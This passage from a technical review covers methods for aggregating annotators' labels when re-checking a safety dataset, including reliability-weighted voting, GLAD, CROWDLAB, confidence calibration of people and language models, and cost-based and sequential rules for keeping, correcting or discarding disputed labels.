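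Estimating annotator reliability can help a lot when most annotators are guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that a majority vote fails if perfect experts make up too small a share of a large crowd, while Dawid-Skene can still find the experts because they agree with one another. With 5 experts and 95 people who answer at random, the majority is right only about 70% of the time.

### How many annotators a target error rate requires

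Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, work out how fast errors can possibly disappear as a panel grows. For two classes and independent annotators, the number needed to reach an error rate ε is approximately

m = ln(1/ε)/I, where I is the average of −ln(2√(p(1 − p))) over the annotators

For annotators who are right 80% of the time, I is 0.223. An error rate of 1% then requires about 21 annotators.

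The formula is exact only in the limit of very large panels, and it overstates how many annotators small panels need. By direct calculation, 13 annotators are enough at 80% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the formula gives 226, but the true number is about 130. The formula is more useful for comparisons, because both it and the direct calculation give a number about ten times as large at 60% accuracy as at 80%.

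The formula also shows how much reliability weights can reduce the number of annotators needed. Suppose half the panel is right 95% of the time and the other half guesses. For a 1% error rate, the formula gives 11 annotators with the best weights, while a separate formula that Gao and colleagues derive for simple majority voting gives 28. Exact calculation again gives smaller numbers, but the ratio is similar. If all annotators were equally accurate, the two formulas would give the same number.

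No method can do better than these figures, and a real method also has to estimate the weights. Gao and colleagues prove that Dawid-Skene reaches the same limit if its estimates of the error rates are accurate enough. Correlated errors can make a 1% error rate impossible to achieve.

### Taking difficulty into account

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each annotator. The probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

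1/(1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ is larger for easier items. The product αᵢβⱼ is the log-odds weight of the vote. An annotator with an ability of 1.39 is right 80% of the time when β is 1, 94% when it is 2 and 59% when it is 0.25. An annotator with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the right answer, and the model reverses those votes.

Since β multiplies every vote on a request equally, it can't change which of two labels wins if both were equally likely before the votes. It still helps choose labels indirectly, because a mistake on an easy request lowers an annotator's estimated ability more than a mistake on a hard one. It also helps identify doubtful results, since a 3–1 vote is weaker evidence on a hard request than on an easy one.

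In GLAD, β is always positive, so any annotator with positive ability has at least an even chance of labelling every item correctly. The model therefore can't represent a misleading request that most capable annotators get wrong, such as the programmer's question about killing a frozen process. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out that GLAD also doesn't allow for annotators who are better at one class than the other, which Dawid-Skene does, while Dawid-Skene ignores difficulty.

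Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD in a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper describes the panel as having 25 good annotators for each bad one, but that ratio must be reversed, because majority vote would almost never be wrong if 48 of the 50 annotators were right at least 95% of the time. The simulation therefore probably shows GLAD's advantage when very few annotators are good.

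The improvement on real data was smaller. Online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, giving about 22 labels per photograph. Two experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile insincere would have scored 64%.

GLAD can also be slow. In *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), it had the third-highest average accuracy among the existing methods, but it took more than three hours on a dataset with 569,000 labels, compared with 3.5 seconds for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues report about ten minutes for a million images, so the running time probably depends largely on the implementation. At either speed, 4,500 labels should take very little time.

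### Adding a trained classifier

Dawid-Skene and GLAD use only the votes and ignore the content of the examples. CROWDLAB also uses the predictions of a trained classifier, which helps most for examples with only one or two labels. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, developed it at Cleanlab, a company that makes data-cleaning software. It uses the same kind of weighted average as the *ActiveLab* score:

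probability of a class = (w_M × classifier's probability + Σ wⱼ × probability implied by vote j)/(w_M + Σ wⱼ)

Each vote counts as a probability P for the chosen class, where P is the average rate at which annotators agree with the majority. The other classes share the rest equally. An annotator's weight wⱼ is 1 − (1 − sⱼ)/(1 − A), where sⱼ is the annotator's rate of agreement with other annotators and A is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The classifier's weight w_M is the same formula with sⱼ replaced by the classifier's rate of agreement with the majority, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per example.

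Suppose P is 85%, each annotator's weight is 0.4 and the classifier's weight is 1.2. Two annotators call a request safe, one calls it unsafe, and the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 90%. The weighted average for "unsafe" is 64%, so the resulting label is "unsafe" even though two of the three annotators chose "safe".

Unlike Bayes' rule, an average can't raise the score above the higher of P and the classifier's probability, even when ten annotators and the classifier all favour "unsafe". This is too cautious if the annotators are independent, but it gives some protection if they are correlated. The score is therefore safer to use for ranking doubtful labels than as a literal probability.

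Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on a subset of the human labels in CIFAR-10H, drawn mainly from the least accurate annotators. Each method ranked the majority-vote labels from most to least doubtful. The table shows the error rate at the top of each ranking divided by the error rate in a random sample, using the better of two classifiers.

| Method | Top 100 labels | Top 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
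| Share of annotators who agree | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| GLAD | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| Classifier alone | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| CROWDLAB | 20.9 | 13.8 |

All the weighted methods were far better than simple agreement, but the classifier alone did nearly as well as CROWDLAB and slightly better in the top 100. Most of CROWDLAB's advantage over Dawid-Skene therefore seems to come from the classifier, not from its annotator weights. On the complete dataset, with about 50 labels per image, a simple majority was already highly accurate, so other methods could improve on it only slightly.

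Cleanlab's *Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data* gives a more favourable example, with 50 simulated annotators who each label about a tenth of the examples. Majority vote is right 90.5% of the time and CROWDLAB 97.6%. But the three classes form compact clusters, which are easy for a classifier to learn.

If maintainers train the classifier on the old labels, its vote partly repeats those labels, and the re-annotation is no longer fully blind. The classifiers that learned to call memos letters would then vote to keep the errors that the annotators are supposed to correct. Training only on fresh labels avoids this but leaves the classifier with much less data.

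### Spammers and dissenters

Some maintainers go further than weighting and remove annotators who seem to be spammers (people who answer without reading). *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, each rated the same 350 items for harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers, about their working experiences.

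Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers. The methods were average agreement with other annotators, a related score that allows for ambiguous items, and MACE, which estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming. Removing annotators improves the classification of spammers only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the survey, no method met this condition at any cut-off. On the safety ratings, agreement and MACE did, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators.

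Once the methods had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators. The variety of answers also generally shrank, because many of those removed were honest people with minority opinions. Most of the real spammers were hard to tell apart from everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. An annotator who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so a filter based on agreement tends to keep that person and remove a thoughtful annotator who disagrees with the majority.

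Reliability weights can be wrong in the same way. If 2,000 of the 10,000 requests are truly unsafe, a spammer who marks everything "safe" is right 80% of the time. Based on overall accuracy alone, that spammer would get a weight of 1.39, the same as an honest re-annotator in the running example. Estimating error rates separately for each class solves this. The spammer marks 100% of safe requests and 100% of unsafe requests "safe", so their vote gets a weight of ln(1/1), or zero.

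Dissenters are harder to deal with. Fleisig and colleagues tested removal rather than down-weighting, but the two can have similar effects. If an annotator matches the consensus 60% of the time and the others match it 90% of the time, the dissenter's vote has less than a fifth of the weight of anyone else's. That low weight may be right where the safety policy gives a clear answer, but on borderline requests it makes the majority's reading of the policy correct by definition.

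Both datasets asked for opinions, so the results may not carry over to questions with a definite answer. It would still be sensible for maintainers to base weights on gold questions with undisputed answers, and not on agreement alone. When several low-weight annotators give the same answer against the majority, maintainers could also send the request to an expert, since people who answer at random would seldom agree so consistently.

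## What is an annotator's confidence worth?

An annotator's reliability is measured over many answers, but their confidence can vary from one answer to the next. Someone who is right 80% of the time may be nearly certain how to label a request for a cake recipe but guess on a borderline question about medicines. A weight based on reliability alone would be 1.39 for both answers. If the annotator reported their confidence accurately, maintainers could give the second answer less weight.

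Suppose each of three annotators guesses on a third of the requests and is right 95% of the time on the rest. Suppose also that whether one annotator guesses on a request is independent of whether the others do. A simple majority is then right 90% of the time. If the annotators report which answers are guesses and maintainers ignore those answers, the result is right 95% of the time. This gain disappears if all three guess on the same requests, because nobody has a better answer to follow, but low confidence would still show which results need an expert.

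### Three measures of confidence

People and models can both state a confidence, such as 90%. Maintainers can also measure a language model's confidence in two ways that aren't available for people. Before writing "safe" or "unsafe", a model computes a probability for each possible token, or piece of text, and maintainers can use the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. They can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often it repeats its answer. If eight out of ten answers are "unsafe", the agreement is 80%.

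These measures can differ widely for the same model and task. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of responses, one of which was subtly wrong in each pair. They calculated each model's calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4.1 picked the right response 63% of the time. Its calibration error was 26 percentage points for stated confidence, 35 for agreement across ten samples and 34 for token probability. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 90% when stated and 98% by the other two measures.

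Agreement across samples can be high even when the label is wrong, because a model may misread a request the same way every time. For nine of the 14 models, agreement had a larger calibration error than stated confidence did. Six of the models scored below 50% when choosing between two responses, which is worse than guessing, so the pairs may have been misleading or the scoring unusually strict. Calibration errors on ordinary labelling are probably smaller.

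A useful confidence measure must also separate right answers from wrong ones. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Uncertainty computed from token probabilities separates their right and wrong answers much better. Recalibration can't help when a model outputs 95% for everything, because it would replace every 95% with the model's overall accuracy, which the reliability weight already uses.

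### Recalibrating stated confidence

Taken at face value, a stated confidence of 90% has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If an annotator's 90% answers are right only 70% of the time, the correct weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Suppose this annotator calls a request safe at 90% confidence, an ordinary re-annotator who is right 80% of the time calls it unsafe, and both labels were equally likely beforehand. The face-value weight gives a 69% probability that the request is safe, while the correct weight gives 37%.

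The distortion can be even larger near certainty. Taken at face value, a stated confidence of 99% has a weight of 4.60, and a stated 100% has an infinite weight. A perfect score on a short test of gold questions also produces an infinite weight.

The direct remedy is to check a sample of the annotator's answers at each level of confidence and replace the stated confidence with the observed accuracy. That takes many checked answers. Temperature scaling needs fewer because it estimates only one number, T, and divides the log-odds of every stated confidence by it. For the annotator above, T is 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6, so a stated 99% becomes 85% and a stated 60% becomes 54%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence. A related method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant to all the log-odds.

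A correction to stated confidence that is fitted to one kind of task can make the confidence less accurate on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had language models state the probability that a given answer was correct, in eight areas such as arithmetic, computer code and summaries. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. In the main test, on eight small models, a correction called Platt scaling, fitted in one area, made the Brier score worse in another 34% of the time. Another correction, temperature scaling, fitted on only 16 checked answers from the new area, made it worse 9% of the time.

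The constant in Platt scaling is probably part of the problem, since it partly reflects how many answers were correct in the original area. Each comparison used only 24 test answers, so the individual results are noisy, but it is fairly clear that maintainers should fit the correction on suspect requests that an expert has checked, even if there are only a few. Afrin and Shihab found the same pattern in the one frontier model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling from another area did harm on average, and fitting it on 16 answers from the new area helped.

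Maintainers also need to reconsider any confidence cut-off after recalibrating. Afrin and Shihab tried accepting answers with at least 50% confidence. Recalibrating with data from other areas reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and made the resulting decisions more costly.

### How well calibrated are AI models?

Recent tests mostly find that models are overconfident, but the degree varies greatly between models and tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

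This pattern is a problem for re-annotation because suspect requests tend to be hard. A correction fitted on easy gold questions could even raise a model's confidence on suspect requests, when that confidence should fall.

In one of the tests, the models saw an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. Their average estimate was higher than the actual share of correct answers, which was 52%. This bias towards accepting the answer they were shown is another reason to hide the existing label from a re-annotator.

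In a test about life expectancy, models that reason at length before answering estimated their own accuracy more closely than other models did. Each model guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that its guess was within a certain number of years. For the reasoning models, the stated chance averaged 53.5%, and the true chance was 54.2%. For the other models, the stated chance averaged 66.5%, and the true chance was 52.8%.

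ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 difficult four-option questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and a quarter of the questions asked about things the models had no way of knowing. The results are a better warning against trusting an untested model than a guide to calibration on a safety policy.

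Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on actual labelling. The models judged whether paragraphs of company reports met particular accounting rules, and gave a probability for each of three labels. Human analysts labelled 8,837 rule-paragraph pairs on which the models disagreed. On those pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 18% of the time and its calibration error was 81 percentage points, so it was almost certain of nearly every answer. The other two models were right 67% and 74% of the time, with calibration errors of 21 and 22 points.

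These figures exaggerate the problem, since at least one model had to be wrong on every disputed pair. The analysts also disagreed with each other fairly often. But maintainers would most like to use confidence on disputed examples, and there a model's stated near-certainty was almost no evidence that it was right.

Akasukpe and colleagues also tried temperature scaling without known answers, estimating the true labels and each model's temperature together. This reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error to 51 points and Gemini's to 12, but raised Claude's from 21 to 28. The method can't distinguish a model that is rightly confident from one that merely agrees with the estimated labels, so it is safer to set the temperatures using a few expert labels.

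### Do confidence weights improve the vote?

Weighting votes by raw stated confidence has helped little. Akasukpe and colleagues found that averaging the models' stated probabilities was right 64.2% of the time and a simple majority vote 64.1%. When every model is close to certain, averaging probabilities is nearly the same as counting votes. Tian and colleagues combined the votes of several models and got 80.0% with or without confidence weights.

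People's confidence was no more useful in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, by Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021). About 200 online workers said whether cluttered pictures contained a particular shape and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A simple majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence were each right 71% of the time.

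Yasmin and colleagues then rescaled each person's confidence so that their lowest value became 0 and their highest 100. They gave the averages to classifiers trained on pictures with known answers. This raised accuracy from 72–76% to 80–82% on the set of pictures that varied more in difficulty, but lowered it by one to five points on the more uniform set. The two sets contained only 72 and 64 pictures, so these differences amount to a few pictures each.

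Rescaling treats everyone's lowest and highest values as equally meaningful. In *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (2013), Oyama, Baba and colleagues instead estimated how reliable each worker's confidence was. They had 100 workers identify the birds in the same ten photographs and found a correlation of 0.455 between workers' average confidence and their accuracy. More confident workers tended to be more accurate, but many workers were clearly overconfident or underconfident.

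Their method extends the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It first converts each worker's confidence to "high" or "low", using that worker's own median as the dividing line. It then estimates four more numbers for each worker: the chance of reporting high confidence for each combination of true label and given label. If these chances depend only on whether the answer is right, the weight of a high-confidence vote is

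ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(r/w)

Here p is the worker's accuracy, r is the share of right answers that the worker gives with high confidence, and w is the corresponding share of wrong answers. For a low-confidence vote, 1 − r and 1 − w replace r and w.

If a worker is right 80% of the time and reports high confidence on 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a high-confidence vote has a weight of 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08, which corresponds to 89% accuracy. A low-confidence vote has a weight of 1.39 − 0.56 = 0.83, which corresponds to 70%. If another worker reports high confidence on 90% of both right and wrong answers, the second term is zero, so confidence doesn't change the weight of that worker's votes.

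With five workers per bird photograph, this method was far more accurate than either majority voting or ordinary Dawid-Skene, but with 50, majority voting did just as well. Oyama and colleagues also collected ten answers to each of 120 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. With all ten answers, using confidence again gave no advantage over majority voting. With an average of five answers per question, a simpler version that assumes everyone has the same confidence habits did best, and the version that models each worker separately came second. Oyama and colleagues suggest that the simpler version did better because workers' average confidence varied less on these questions than on the photographs.

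Confidence therefore seems most useful when each example has few votes, which is the usual situation in re-annotation. But the evidence is thin, because the strongest result comes from ten photographs. Estimating individual habits also requires enough answers from each worker. If 100 people share 4,500 labels equally, each gives 45 answers, of which about nine are wrong. That is too few to measure how often each person is confidently wrong, so the shared version would probably be the better choice.

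*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* concludes, more pessimistically, that confidence reports bring no improvement once votes are combined optimally. That can't be true of every panel, since the three annotators at the start of this section gained five points by reporting when they were guessing. But they could have gained as much by skipping the requests they guessed on, which is easier than stating a probability.

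### Rewarding honest confidence

Annotators have a reason to exaggerate if confident answers bring them more money or influence. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes this incentive by giving the honest probability the highest expected reward. Suppose maintainers pay a bonus of 10 cents multiplied by 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). An annotator who is 70% sure can expect 7.9 cents for stating 70%, 7.5 cents for stating 90% and 7.0 cents for stating 100%.

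Annotators earn the most by reporting their true confidence, but reporting 90% when they are 70% sure costs them less than half a cent, which many might not notice. Maintainers can calculate the bonus only where they know the answer, so they have to mix gold questions in with the suspect examples. If maintainers paid for agreement with the majority instead, annotators would earn the most by predicting what others will say.

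Oka, Okimoto and colleagues, in *A Pricing mechanism for task quality-control in crowdsourcing*, proposed a scheme in which workers reveal their confidence by choosing between payment plans. For example, one plan might pay 6 cents for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one, while a riskier plan pays 8 and nothing. The riskier plan is the better choice only for a worker who is more than two thirds sure of the answer. Similarly, developers can reward models for reporting their confidence accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used proper scoring rules to train models to state calibrated probabilities.

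*Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (2022) compared three ways of having people label sounds: with no question about confidence, with a simple question about it, and with a betting scheme. Both the question and the betting scheme improved the quality of yes-or-no labels. The simple question may therefore provide much of the benefit with less effort.

In the same experiment, averaging annotators' probabilities, instead of first rounding them to yes or no, matched the quality of ten annotators with fewer people. Rounding discards the difference between 55% and 95%, which matters most when there are few answers to average. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly argues for keeping a language model's probability for every category when its labels are used in a statistical analysis. But people don't always use a probability scale well. Oyama and colleagues cite a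 study of test-takers in which more than 60% of the stated probabilities were 0% or 100%.

### Finding wrong labels with token probabilities

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) used models' confidence to look for wrong labels in four existing datasets, whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. The researchers gave 160 examples from each dataset to four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), using four differently worded prompts for each model. Each run produced token probabilities for "consistent" and "inconsistent". Averaging these over the 16 runs gave each example a combined label and a confidence in that label.

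Two team members then reviewed the examples where the combined label contradicted the existing one. They worked separately without seeing either label, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Their answers matched on 76% of examples before the discussion and 93% after it. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
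|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The samples are small, so Nahum and colleagues also calculated lower limits for the error rates in the full datasets. These limits range from 3.0% for PAWS to 15.8% for BEGIN. The review counted a label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so it missed any mistakes the models shared with the original annotators.

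The existing label was wrong in slightly under half of all disputes, but when the annotator was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors.

The two-thirds figure for answers with more than 95% confidence doesn't show that the models were overconfident. The average error rate across the four datasets was 13%. At that base rate, when an annotator who is right exactly 95% of the time contradicts a label, Bayes' rule gives only a 74% chance that the label is wrong.

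The 95% threshold is also strict. Even if 15 of the 16 runs give a label a probability of 100%, the average exceeds 95% only if the last run gives that label more than 20%. The score therefore reflects agreement between models and prompts as well as token probability. Combining more runs improved error detection.

Nahum and colleagues then used the same method to clean training data without human review. They either removed the flagged examples or flipped their labels, then trained a smaller language model on the result. With a high confidence threshold, this improved the model's performance by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than removing. Making the same changes to randomly chosen examples brought no improvement. Flipping keeps the dataset at full size, but it fixes more errors than it introduces only if over half of the flagged labels are wrong. In the reviewed sample, over half of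 the labels disputed with more than 95% confidence were wrong, but this was not true of disputed labels overall.

The corrected test labels also raised language models' measured performance by up to 15%. Part of that increase was inevitable, because the review could change a label only where the combined models' answer differed from it, and every change replaced the label with that answer. Several of the models whose scores rose were also used to choose which labels to review.

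These experiments used token probabilities, not stated confidence, so they don't show that asking a model how sure it is would find wrong labels equally well. Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so Nahum and colleagues suggest estimating them by repeated sampling. With a single model, however, this is the same measure that had a calibration error of 35 points for GPT-4.1. Maintainers who have to rely on sampling should at least vary the models and prompts, and check some of the high-confidence disputes by hand before changing any labels.

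## When should a disputed example be kept, corrected or discarded?

The simplest disagreement rules discard an example when a fixed number of annotators vote against its label. The table shows what five such rules do to the 10,000 requests in the running example if annotators err independently.

| Votes needed to discard | Wrong labels removed (recall) | Right labels lost | Precision | Share wrong among the requests left |
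|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 896 (90%) | 936 | 49% | 1.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 512 (51%) | 72 | 88% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 942 (94%) | 521 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 737 (74%) | 60 | 92% | 2.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 328 (33%) | 3 | 99% | 7.0% |

Discarding a request when 2 of 3 annotators dispute its label removes most of the errors but also a tenth of the good requests, and leaves 8,168 requests. Discarding only when all 3 dispute it leaves 9,416 requests, but almost half of the errors remain. With five annotators, discarding when 3 dispute the label leaves 8,537 requests, very few of them mislabelled, and discarding when 4 do leaves 9,202. The 4-of-5 rule removes more errors than the 3-of-3 rule and loses fewer good requests, but it requires 50,000 new labels instead of 30,000.

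Each precision figure averages over votes of different strength. The 2-of-3 rule treats a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote, although a 2–1 vote is much weaker evidence that the label is wrong. The 3-of-5 rule has the same weakness, since it removes 205 wrong labels and 461 right ones on 3–2 votes. It makes more sense to set a threshold for the chance that a label is wrong and apply it to each vote split separately.

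### What each mistake costs

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let c be the cost of losing an example with a right label, and k the cost of keeping one with a wrong label. If P is the chance that the label is wrong, discarding the example costs (1 − P)c on average and keeping it costs Pk. Discarding is cheaper when

P > c/(c + k)

If keeping a bad example is as harmful as losing a good one, the threshold for discarding an example is a 50% chance that its label is wrong. If keeping a bad example is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%. In the running example, a 2–1 vote against a label means a 31% chance of an error, which is enough to discard the request under the 20% threshold, but the 50% threshold requires a margin of two votes.

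The best fixed rule also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. If a lost good example counts as 1 and a surviving bad one as 4, the 3-of-5 rule has the lowest weighted total in the table (753, compared with 1,111 for 4 of 5). If both count as 1, the 4-of-5 rule has the lowest total (323, compared with 579 for 3 of 5).

Few maintainers can put a price on a wrong label. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) reports that pricing errors proved too difficult in work with a commercial crowdsourcing platform, but that customers can usually name an error rate they would tolerate. Maintainers who can name such a rate can use the last column of the table. If they can accept 3% wrong labels, for example, they could choose the 4-of-5 rule.

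The formula gives poor results when k is very large. If k is more than nine times c, the threshold falls below 10%, and following the formula means discarding every request that nobody has re-annotated. The formula wrongly treats c as fixed. Losing one recipe question out of thousands does almost no harm, but when examples of a kind are rare, each further deletion does more harm than the last.

Correcting the label is a third option, so discarding a mislabelled request also loses the good example it could have become. Compared with having the request and its right label, discarding it always means a loss of c, and having it with a wrong label means a loss of c + k. With two classes, if P is the probability that the current label is wrong, the expected loss is P(c + k) from keeping the label and (1 − P)(c + k) from correcting it. The choice with the lowest expected loss is to keep the label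 if P is below c/(c + k), correct it if P is above k/(c + k), and discard the example in between.

When k is four times c, this means keeping examples below 20%, correcting those above 80% and discarding those in between. The table shows the result of applying these thresholds to three votes on each of the 10,000 requests.

| Vote on the existing label | Chance it is wrong | Action | Wrong labels | Right labels |
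|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 against | 88% | Correct | 512 | 72 |
| 2–1 against | 31% | Discard | 384 | 864 |
| 2–1 in favour | 2.7% | Keep | 96 | 3,456 |
| 3–0 in favour | 0.2% | Keep | 8 | 4,608 |

The resulting dataset has 8,752 requests, of which 176 (2.0%) are mislabelled. If k is no greater than c, there is no middle range, and maintainers should keep or correct every example. With more than two classes, correction needs stronger evidence, because annotators who agree that the old label is wrong may still disagree about the new one.

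### Asking until one side leads

A fixed panel collects as many labels for an obvious request as for a difficult one. A sequential rule collects labels one at a time and stops when one side leads by a set margin. If a label is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading side is right by 4, a lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1 and is wrong 5.9% of the time. A lead of three gives odds of 64 to 1 and is wrong 1.5% of the time.

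The average number of labels needed depends on how fast the lead grows. Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. When voting stops at a lead of two, the right answer is ahead by an average of 2 × (0.941 − 0.059) = 1.76 votes, so this rule needs an average of 1.76/0.6, or about 2.9 labels. Stopping at a lead of three needs about 4.8. A fixed panel needs five labels to reduce its error rate to 5.8%, and nine to reduce it to 2.0%.

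When most labels are right to begin with, correcting a label should require a larger lead in votes than keeping it. If 10% of labels are wrong, maintainers might keep a label as soon as the votes for it lead by one, and correct it when the votes against it lead by three. Applied to all 10,000 requests, this rule fixes 753 wrong labels and spoils 106 correct ones, which leaves 353 errors, and it uses about 17,600 new labels. Correcting a label when 4 of 5 votes go against it leaves 323 errors but uses about 26,700 new labels, even if the review of each request stops as soon as the outcome is certain.

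These figures assume that all requests are equally easy. If annotators are evenly split on a request, one side will eventually reach a lead of three, after nine labels on average, but which side does is random. The odds formula would still give a 1.5% chance of a mistake.

Abraham and colleagues avoid this by requiring a larger lead as labels accumulate. Their rule stops collecting labels when the lead exceeds C√t, where t is the number of labels so far and a higher C requires a larger lead. When two answers are evenly matched, chance typically produces a lead of around √t, so a lead well above that is evidence of a real preference. If C also grows slowly with t, the rule rarely stops on an evenly split question. The number of labels required is roughly proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap between the shares of the two leading answers. A question that splits annotators 55 to 45 therefore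 takes about 36 times as many labels as one that splits them 80 to 20.

That is too many for most budgets. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, subtract a term that grows with t, so the rule stops when the lead reaches

C√t − εt

With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, the required lead rises to 5 votes after 25 labels, then falls to zero after 100. The rule makes more mistakes on near-ties but uses fewer labels on them. In simulations, values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of labels used. On 800 sentence pairs from the study by Snow and colleagues, the rule used an average of six labels per pair and had about the same error rate as a majority vote of all ten.

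The same paper analyses 250,000 answers from a Microsoft labelling platform, where questions ranged almost evenly from easy to very hard. The worst ninth of workers erred more often than the best ninth, by 4 percentage points on the easiest ninth of questions and by 50 points on the hardest. The majority answer counted as correct, so part of that difference may be dissent rather than error. The difference still supports giving better annotators more weight the longer a vote goes on, which improved results in the paper's simulations.

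*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) derives the best rule for when to stop collecting labels if the number per example is capped. The rule minimises the chance of a wrong decision plus a fixed price for each label. It adds up the votes, weighted by reliability, and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower boundary. The boundaries move closer together as the cap approaches, because another label is then less likely to improve the decision, and they meet at the cap.

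An algorithm can calculate the stopping boundaries in advance by working backwards from the maximum number of labels. At that maximum, the only choice is to accept the more likely answer. One label earlier, the algorithm compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from requesting another label, and it repeats this comparison at each earlier step back to the start. The same calculation determines which annotator to ask next, and it can weight one kind of mistake more heavily than the other.

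On the same 800 sentence pairs, this test was right 92.1% of the time with 3,438 labels, compared with 92.9% when Li and colleagues used all 8,000. The test collected all ten labels for each of the first 200 pairs, 2,000 in total, to estimate each worker's reliability. The other 600 pairs needed an average of only 2.4 labels each. On 108 photographs of birds, the test was right 85.7% of the time with 1,253 labels, compared with 89.1% with all 4,212. More than 1,000 of those 1,253 labels were used for the initial reliability estimates. Most of the labels in both cases therefore went towards estimating the annotators' reliability, which maintainers wouldn't have to repeat if they used the same panel again.

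Sequential rules are less useful for repeated answers from a single language model. *ConSol* (2025), for example, applies a sequential test to a model's two most frequent answers and stops sampling once one is clearly more common. This saves computation, but it shows only which answer the model tends to give, not whether that answer is right.

With several models, it is better to ask whether the next one adds anything new. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of examples with known answers to measure how much each model improves on those already in the panel, and stop adding models when the gain is too small. On a set of safety judgements, this method used 2.3 models per example and was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a simple panel of all seven and 83.5% for the best single model. On one set of preference comparisons, it stopped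 after a single model, and using all seven slightly lowered accuracy. But on difficult mathematics problems, the full panel was about one percentage point more accurate.

### Deferring to an expert

Some disputes are worth sending to an expert. Suppose that an expert's decision costs a per example and is always right, and that discarding an example loses value c. For a doubtful example, asking the expert is then better than discarding if a is less than c, and worse if a is greater than c.

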